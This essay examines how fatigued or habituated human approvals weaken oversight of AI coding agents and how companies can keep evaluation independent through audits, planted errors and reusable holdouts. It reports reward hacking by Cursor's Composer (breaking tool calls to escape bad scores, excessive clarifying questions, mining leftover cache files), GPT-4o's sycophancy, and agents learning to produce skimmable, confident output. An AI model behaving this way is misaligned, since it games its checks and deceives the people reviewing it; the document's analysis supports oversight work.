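People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which is known as automation bias. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people answer so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

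The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. At that rate, a decision about a plan carries at most 0.96 bits of information, compared with at most 0.19 bits for a decision about a permission request at the 97% acceptance rate.

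A high approval rate could simply mean that nearly all the commands are safe. To test whether reviewers catch dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

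Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and people approve 97% of the safe ones. An approval from reviewers like these testers would lower the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. After 50 requests, an approval would lower it only to 0.98%.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with its classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would and may have tired of the work sooner, and so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. But developers also answer long runs of harmless requests, so their attention could well decline in the same way.

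Approving a permission request is also a narrower judgment than approving code in review. A user who lets the agent run a command thinks it is safe, or wants to get on with the work, and has not yet seen the finished code. Even software built to interpret these decisions can infer too much from them. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

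*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions. Participants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. That matters for any product that uses past approvals to decide what the agent may do without asking.

Habit and trust are harder to tell apart in real code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth, comments on the code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period.

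Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so justified trust would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. Experience and date are hard to separate, though, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. The study did not measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

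Fewer manual approvals do not always mean less supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead, although they also set more ambitious tasks, which can go wrong in more ways. A user who interrupts has to notice something without being prompted, so an interruption is probably better evidence of a problem than an approval is of good work.

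### The proposed feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training can make such lapses worse. In the loop they describe, a tired reviewer's approval of a fluent explanation counts as a success, so the agent learns to write more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. The next reviewer then has even less reason to look closely, and the cycle repeats. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as reviewers sometimes approve work they haven't examined well.

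There is good evidence for the early steps. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Participants in the browser studies approved wrong answers because the process sounded reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues point to earlier research in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for reviewing, but the evidence for a lasting loss is weaker. It includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which they describe as initial evidence.

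Companies treat acceptance as success. GitHub, for example, cited higher acceptance rates as proof that its training had worked. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a stricter measure for research. It counts a session as a "verified success" if a model judges that the user achieved their goal and there is at least one hard sign of it, such as a commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. Many sessions that produced the silent defects Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed would probably count as verified successes, because the code passed its tests and the user was satisfied.

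Experiments have also shown that training for approval can teach a model to mislead the people who judge it. The newly trained agent's outputs may then make reviewers less attentive than before, but this remains conjecture. Nobody has followed the same reviewers and the same agent through several rounds of training to see whether it happens. Training could also make approvals less reliable without making reviewers any less careful, as seems to have happened with the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

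Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan while it unfolds. They add that agents' abilities are changing too fast for people to keep up. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved between rounds, which gives the objection some support, but they had received reports on how their earlier work performed.

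Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They agree that both are necessary, but reply that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation closely, and that a wrong explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. The interface that raised confidence without much improving accuracy supports their reply.

The third objection is that better-aligned agents will need less review, and that users can give low ratings to outputs that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable outputs, and so are unlikely to give such outputs low ratings. Mitchell and colleagues would accept training on approvals only if the company checked the approvals against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing. They propose remedies, including rotating reviewers and planting known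 errors, to interrupt the loop at several points.

### More changes without more reversals

If careless approval were letting many more faults through, some of them should be discovered later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this among 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

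Human review did not keep pace. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

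The result is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of thin review. The agents' changes may have been good enough to need less checking, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The comments that disappeared may also have rarely concerned faults serious enough to undo a change. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. He and colleagues also did not study whether anyone trained the agents on these developers' decisions, so their result bears on the effects of less human review, and only indirectly on training.

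Reviewers checked AI-written changes at least as closely as others. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The decline in scrutiny seems to stem more from the volume of code than from misplaced trust in AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes that used AI, and to 46% for changes that did not.

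A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. The revert rate is therefore a reasonable guide to faults that break something soon after release. A missing permission check breaks nothing until someone exploits it, and a developer who found it would probably add the check and keep the rest of the change. Rapid growth also makes the share of reversals look lower, because developers are undoing changes from earlier months, when there were fewer. At this company, reversals per developer increased by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8.

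Even so, reversals can provide information that approvals lack. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the developer approved 99% of each agent's work, including 40 bad changes by the first agent and 190 by the second. If the team later found and reverted one in 20 of these bad changes, it would revert two by the first agent and nine or ten by the second, and the difference would be clear over several thousand changes. But if the hidden faults were all missing permission checks that no user ever came across, the team would revert none of them.

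## Reports from products that train on user feedback

Companies also train on whether a model's code stays in place and whether the user complains. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has described two such systems. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The editor took the name Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026), but both systems predate the new name.

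### Tab and the decision to show nothing

Tab is Cursor's code-completion model. Whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change and may display it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Unwanted suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's Copilot had used a separate filter for this. In 2022 a programmer found that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor trained Tab itself instead. The engineers illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing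 nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which varies its suggestions at random and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Each update requires suggestions from the current version, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

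The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If developers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Nearly all the benefit to developers therefore comes from fewer interruptions. Because Tab selects which suggestions developers see, the acceptance rate doesn't describe independently selected cases. Developers also can't correct Tab for withholding a good suggestion, because they never see it.

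### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Cursor records how users respond to the current version and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to increase those rewards and tests the new version to check that it is not significantly worse than the last one. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

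Jackson and colleagues say they move this fast because training on an older version's data would be harder and would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. They say they use real interactions because a developer is much harder to simulate than a developer's computer. Simulated computers also have limits. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

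Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. With the improved version of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. If 80 of every 100 edits had persisted before, about 82 would have persisted afterwards. The gain is modest for each user, but it applies to everyone who uses the model, and Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

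Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor measures quality when testing changes to the software around its models. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. For another, a language model judges from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as satisfaction, and pasting in an error report counts as dissatisfaction. The orders function without its permission check would count as a success on both measures, since the code stays and the developer moves on.

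Jackson and colleagues do not list the reactions that make up Composer's reward. If persistence and satisfied replies are among them, the A/B test mainly shows that training raised what it was meant to raise. Users presumably want code they can keep, so the result is still good news for them, but it isn't independent evidence about faults they overlook.

The tests before release could supply such evidence, depending on where they come from. Cursor built its own test suite, CursorBench, because public benchmark scores had stopped matching how developers received new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. The research organisation Epoch AI describes CursorBench's tasks as ambiguous, multi-file problems from real Cursor sessions. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) adds that Cursor finds them with a tool that traces committed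 code back to the request that produced it. This makes the tests realistic, but if the graders treat the committed code as the right answer, they will not require a permission check that the original developer forgot.

Checking only for significant regressions can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the tests cannot detect a loss of less than 0.1 points. At four releases a day, a model could in principle lose nearly 12 points in a month if the tests compared each version only with the one before.

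### Two ways of avoiding a bad score

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the structured requests the agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure from lowering its reward.

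For example, if success scored 1 and failure scored −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success would score −0.4 on average. Breaking the tool call removes the example, which is equivalent to scoring 0. The agent would therefore do better by breaking the call on every task where its chance of success is below 50%, and those are the tasks on which it most needs correcting. Composer was in effect selecting which of its own cases counted. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered it.

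The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depends on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged further questions, however many the agent was already asking, and without a change the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though the post does not give the new formula.

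The simulated lunar lander that learned to hover avoided interventions in a similar way. Tab's reward also lets the model earn zero by doing nothing, which works as intended in that product. Whether inaction is a safe default or a loophole depends on whether the user is waiting for a response. A developer who is typing loses little when no suggestion appears, but someone who has asked Composer for a change loses time on a needless question.

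### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the agent can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores feedback. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

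That last argument assumes what is in doubt, and the post's examples only partly support the rest. Cursor's monitoring caught the excess questions, and the post mentions no user complaint about either trick. A single clarifying question can look reasonable to the user who receives it. The problem appears in the rate across many users, which only Cursor can see.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations by looking at more than the score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program and was rewarded for passing the program's tests. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover a deleted function's name and inputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find both workarounds.

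These cases still support one part of Cursor's argument, that training on real work removes loopholes that exist only because a task is artificial. A real developer who asks for a new feature has not first deleted a finished version of it, so the agent has no remnants to find.

Training on user feedback cannot remove faults that developers fail to notice, and they have little time to notice them, since Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The table sorts some faults by when a developer would probably discover them. These times are estimates.

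| Fault | When the developer would probably notice | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not start | At once | Penalised |
| Orders sorted the wrong way | On opening the page | Usually penalised |
| Code works only for the example that the developer tried | When different data arrive | Often rewarded first |
| Program slowly runs out of memory | After days or weeks of use | Rewarded first |
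| Missing permission check | Perhaps never | Rewarded |

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment likewise caught visible failures far more readily than silent defects.

The best reply to this objection is that a product with many users collects even rare corrections in large numbers. Even if only two developers in 100 reject code because it lacks a permission check, Cursor would get 2,000 such rejections from 100,000 edits. But the reward also reflects the trouble the check causes the people who test the code. If a correctly written check locks five developers in 100 out of their own test accounts, and they reject the change for that reason, then including the check draws more rejections than omitting it, and training would favor leaving it out. Developers may well be unforgiving, but they object most readily to code that gets in their own way, whereas a missing permission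 check harms their customers.

Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback Cursor receives to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users might return only every few hours to judge a complete result, which would make the signals less frequent but clearer. Each verdict would also cover far more work. The Composer 2.5 post describes this problem in Cursor's simulated tasks, where an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the step that went wrong, such as a list of available tools, and then trains the model to act without the hint as it does with it. This makes the correction much more precise, but someone or something must first locate the mistake.

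Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These could learn each organisation's conventions, which general training would treat as noise. But the corrections would come from fewer people, so if nobody in the organisation looks for permission checks, the model would no longer learn from outsiders who do.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, the model underlying ChatGPT, partly because of how it had used feedback. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

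OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correct answers, safety and whether users like the reply. The update it examines added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

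The thumbs ratings were probably one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

Before the release, the offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests count thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings therefore helped both to train the model and to justify its release.

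OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favorable numbers and launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on the day the account appeared that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release. That many signals offer little protection when none measures the fault in question. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only result that pointed to a problem.

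OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Much as Cursor would predict, real users helped expose within days what the release process had missed, partly because anyone reading the replies could see the flattery.

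Users' ratings of single replies had pushed the model in the wrong direction. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This might reduce flattery that users like at first but later find annoying. But the theory of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a model rewarded over a longer period has more to gain from influencing how users will judge it later.

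The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to spot checks by its staff. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good.

### Whose decisions companies may use

An agent can learn only from decisions that its developer is allowed to collect. GitHub may train on the code that individual Copilot users accept or modify, as well as their prompts, the code around the cursor, file names, movement through a project and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It may share these data with affiliates such as Microsoft, but not with outside AI model providers. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, though it may use snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in one.

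GitHub excludes business accounts from training, so developers on those accounts will use models trained on other people's decisions but not their own. This gives their corrections some of the value of a held-out check, although GitHub excluded them for contractual reasons. The policy also prevents Copilot from learning from reviewers at companies with strict security rules, who may be the ones who most often notice a missing permission check. Individual users who opt out may also differ from those who don't.

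Other companies also train on coding sessions. Feedbagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy* lists a report that Anthropic will train on chats and coding sessions unless users opt out. Cursor says that Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. So feedback from one product can shape a model that people use in another.

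Permission to train on a session does not specify how the company will use it. A model could learn from the session's text without being rewarded for what the developer accepted, learn only from accepted code, or receive a penalty for each rejection, as Tab does. These methods create different incentives, so a policy that covers all of them gives users little idea of what their decisions teach the agent.

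### What the companies leave out

The reports on Tab and Composer give percentage changes without the original rates, the number of users or any margin of error. GitHub reports a rise in acceptance rates but gives no figure for it, and OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave to the thumbs ratings.

None of these reports gives the number of faults in accepted work before and after training, which is a more serious gap for judging oversight. An increase of 2.28% in persistent edits, like the approval rate in the earlier example of 1,000 changes, could mean that training repaired visible faults or that it replaced them with hidden ones. The companies also do not report whether users kept checking as carefully as before. Dissatisfied messages could fall because the agent improved or because people stopped looking closely, and the A/B test can distinguish these explanations only if users were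 equally attentive to both versions.

To their credit, Cursor and OpenAI published failures they might have kept quiet, but they could report only the failures they had found. Cursor was monitoring how often its model edited code, and it found the excessive questions because they lowered that rate. If the model learned to make faulty code look finished, users would keep more of its edits and complain less, so Cursor's published figures would improve.

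## Ways to keep evaluation apart from training

A company would notice that its agent had learned to make faulty code look finished only if it had a count of faults that didn't come from the decisions it trains the agent on. Several designs can supply this count, and they differ in cost and in which sense of independence they protect.

### Random audits

In a random audit, an auditor thoroughly checks each output in a random sample. The agent, its training and its users' opinions don't affect which outputs are chosen, so the selection is independent.

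In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the developer read only the 1,000 that the agent flagged. Without further assumptions, the overall error rate after training could lie anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%. Suppose the company now draws 400 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs at random, and the auditor finds errors in 20 of them, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.05 · 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 points either way. Together with the 20 errors in the flagged outputs, this puts the overall rate between 2.8% and 6.6%. The company doesn't have to assume anything about why the developer read some outputs and not others.

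At ten minutes each, 400 audits take about 67 hours. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many audits. Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many more. The company would have to audit about 6,700 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%. Audits are therefore more useful for estimating roughly how often an agent goes wrong than for choosing between successive weekly versions.

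Detecting rare faults also takes large samples. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* audits is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 audits. With 400 audits the chance is 33%. An auditor who recognises the fault half the time would need about 6,000 audits to reach 95%.

A company needs fewer audits if it knows where a fault is likely to occur. If missing permission checks occur only in changes that query customer data, and those make up a twentieth of all changes, the rate among them is one in 50, and 149 audits of such changes are enough. The company must still select cases at random within that group, and to estimate the rate for all outputs it must weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Because training can change the error rate at any time, a random audit also continues after the company is confident of the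 average, unlike the queue that Lykouris and Weng designed for learning.

The auditor's verdicts would make excellent training data because they are careful and cover work that nobody else read. But suppose the company trains the agent on them and the next audit finds errors in 1% of outputs instead of 5%. Although the new sample is as random as the old one, the agent has now learned from the auditor's verdicts as well as the developer's corrections, so its remaining errors may no longer be independent of what the auditor misses.

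The company can keep the verdicts out of training and still fix known faults by repairing the code directly. If an audit finds a fault so serious that the agent must not repeat it, the company can train the agent on that fault and have someone else do the next audit.

### Reviewers who do not gain from approval

A second reviewer can learn a lot from a small sample of approved work. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the developer approved 99% of each trained agent's work, but 40 of the first agent's approved changes were bad, as were 190 of the second's. Suppose a second reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen approved changes from each agent and recognises half of the faults that the developer missed. That reviewer will find about two faults by the first agent and ten by the second. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the developer will find none in either sample.

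Keeping a reviewer's decisions out of the reward prevents the agent from training directly against that person. But Wen and colleagues' experiment with programmers showed that people whose verdicts never enter training can still catch fewer faults if the training signal shares their weaknesses. The reviewer kept out of training should therefore know things that the reviewer whose corrections train the agent does not, so a security engineer would be a better choice than another member of the same team.

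The engineer's knowledge can also reach the training data indirectly. If the engineer tells colleagues about the missing permission checks, they will start to reject changes for that reason, and the agent will be trained on those rejections. The agent will improve, which is good for customers, but the engineer's check will gradually lose some of its independence. The company can't easily prevent this without forbidding useful conversations.

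Mitchell and colleagues recommend a different kind of separation, in which the person who oversees an agent does not benefit from the approval of its output. In code review, this means someone other than the developer who asked for a change should judge it. Mitchell and colleagues would also replace productivity targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for careful review. A target for the number of merged changes, like the one at the company He and colleagues studied, gives every reviewer a reason to approve.

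These measures protect independent judgement. Another, which Mitchell and colleagues take from earlier research, is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, a developer could list what a change should do, including who may read the data, before opening the agent's code. This takes time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. None of this research shows how well separating the roles works when a company trains an agent on other people's corrections.

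### Planted errors

A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors canaries. A reviewer who misses several can take a break, change tasks or receive more training. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same method and found that the share reviewers caught fell steeply over a session.

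Testing reviewers with planted errors takes few cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80%, give or take 11 points, which is precise enough to reveal a fall to 50%. But the test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone chose to plant. In the example of 1,000 changes, the developer's attention never changed. If a manager planted 50 faults in the same mix as the agent's original ones, the developer would catch 40 of them both before and after training, even though the share of the agent's own faults that the developer caught fell from 80% to 20%. The test can therefore reveal that reviewers' judgement has become less independent, but miss that the agent's errors have shifted towards the kinds reviewers overlook.

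They come closer to measuring both if the company plants copies of faults that reviewers missed and that an audit or a customer's complaint later revealed. The supply of such faults is limited, and it excludes any that nobody has found.

Planting errors also makes faults more frequent, which may help reviewers stay alert, as the labelling experiments suggest. So the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without planted errors.

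The software has to remove every missed error before it enters the project. It must also keep these cases out of the training log, because otherwise a missed error would count as accepted work and training would teach the agent to make it.

Mitchell and colleagues list signs of failing attention that are easier to measure. Reviewers may take less time while approving just as often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A company could also check whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire, which would suggest the feedback loop they describe. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance, and that Goodhart's law applies to it. For example, a reviewer whose manager measures review time can leave the window open to appear to take longer.

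The same idea works on the agent. A tester can ask it to summarise a file that the tester has deleted, and see whether it reports that the file is missing or invents a summary.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some faults in code emerge later, whatever the reviewer thought of it. A company can record which version of the agent wrote each change and count how many of each version's changes developers reverted, patched or linked to an incident within 90 days. Tracking each version separately and counting patches as well as reverts avoids two of the weaknesses of an ordinary revert rate.

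This measure doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so it protects against tired or overly trusting reviewers. It also covers changes that nobody reviewed. Like the revert rate, though, it counts only faults that somebody notices and traces to a change, so it would probably include few missing permission checks.

Measuring delayed outcomes is also slow. Cursor releases a new version of Composer about every five hours, so it could release another 432 before one version's 90 days are over. The results come too late to help decide whether to release a particular version, but they can show whether months of training on corrections have made the agent's work more reliable.

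A measure is useful for evaluation only while it stays out of the reward. If a company rewards its agent for code that survives a day, survival for 90 days is no longer a very independent test, because code whose faults are hard to notice will do better on both. Reports from harmed customers are further from what the company trained on.

### Choosing among many versions

A fixed set of test tasks takes less work than any of these checks, since a company can run every new version of an agent on it automatically. But the company can learn a little about the test from each reported score, even if the tasks stay secret.

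Testing many versions makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass, as in the earlier example of 30 variants. It also inflates the winner's score. Suppose 27 versions of an agent take a test of 400 tasks, and each version would succeed on 80% of such tasks in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 27 will score about 84% on average.

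*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a ranking site before releasing the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows by simulation that a company with weaker models can overtake a competitor by privately testing several and releasing the best, if the competitor submits only one.

Closely related models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between the 27 scores were 0.75, the best score would exceed the true rate by about 2 points instead of 4. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* therefore warns against corrections that assume independent scores. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when scores are correlated, but it may be much too strict. Outsiders usually can't apply any correction exactly, because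 they don't know how many versions the company tried.

Scores reveal more about a test's answers when people use them to decide what to try next. Suppose a test asks which of 400 code changes are faulty, half of them are, and the tester reports only the total score for each answer sheet. Someone who has never seen the code submits 400 sheets of random answers and reverses every answer on any sheet that scores below half. On average, each sheet is then about 52% correct. If this person combines the sheets by taking the majority answer for each change, the result scores about 79%, but they would still score only about 50% on new changes.

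Keeping every adjustment that raises an evaluation score is similar to training on the evaluation, though it happens more slowly and unintentionally. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest for AI, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

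Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their score on one part of the test data and keeps the score on the rest secret until the end. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the two scores generally move together, so tuning to the visible score often does little harm. In one competition, however, the visible scores became almost perfect while the secret ones barely improved.

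### The reusable holdout

A company could collect a new test set for every decision, but good test tasks are expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to use one set many times. Analysts access the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout, which limits what each check reveals.

For each version, the program compares the score on the development tasks with the score on the held-out tasks. If the two are close, it reports only that, which is a single bit of information. If they differ by more than a threshold, the version has overfitted to the development tasks, and the program returns the held-out score with random noise added. The noise keeps any one task from affecting the answer much, so nobody can work out the tasks one by one as the person with the random sheets did.

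Most of the leakage occurs when a version overfits. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times a version overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. Once overfitting reaches that limit, the company needs new data.

They also offer a method, SparseValidate, that returns only a yes or a no, such as whether a version reaches a required score. The reasoning behind it is easy to follow. Suppose the test would mislead the company about a version chosen in advance with probability β. If the company has already received *k* bits of answers, its next version could depend on any of 2^*k* possible records, so the probability of a misleading result is at most

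2^*k* · β.

With β at one in a million, 10 bits raise this limit to about 0.1%, and 20 bits make it useless. But far fewer records are possible if nearly every answer is a yes. For example, 100 versions can produce at most two failures in only 5,051 ways, so the limit for the next version is about 0.5%. A held-out test therefore stays useful for longer if the company uses it to confirm versions that it already expects to pass.

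*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which this work builds on, describes the limits of such methods. For an efficient program that must answer arbitrary questions, the amount of data has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions would need about ten times as many test tasks. With ordinary score reports, the gain for the person with the random sheets depends on the ratio of sheets to tasks, so preventing that gain would take a hundred times as many tasks.

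The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has studied the problem in medical AI, where test data are scarce. In an experiment described in its *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers repeatedly retrained several kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

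For small test sets, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats each proposed change to a model as one of many linked statistical tests. Its procedures limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable change across the sequence, assuming that developers do not deliberately use earlier results to overfit to the test.

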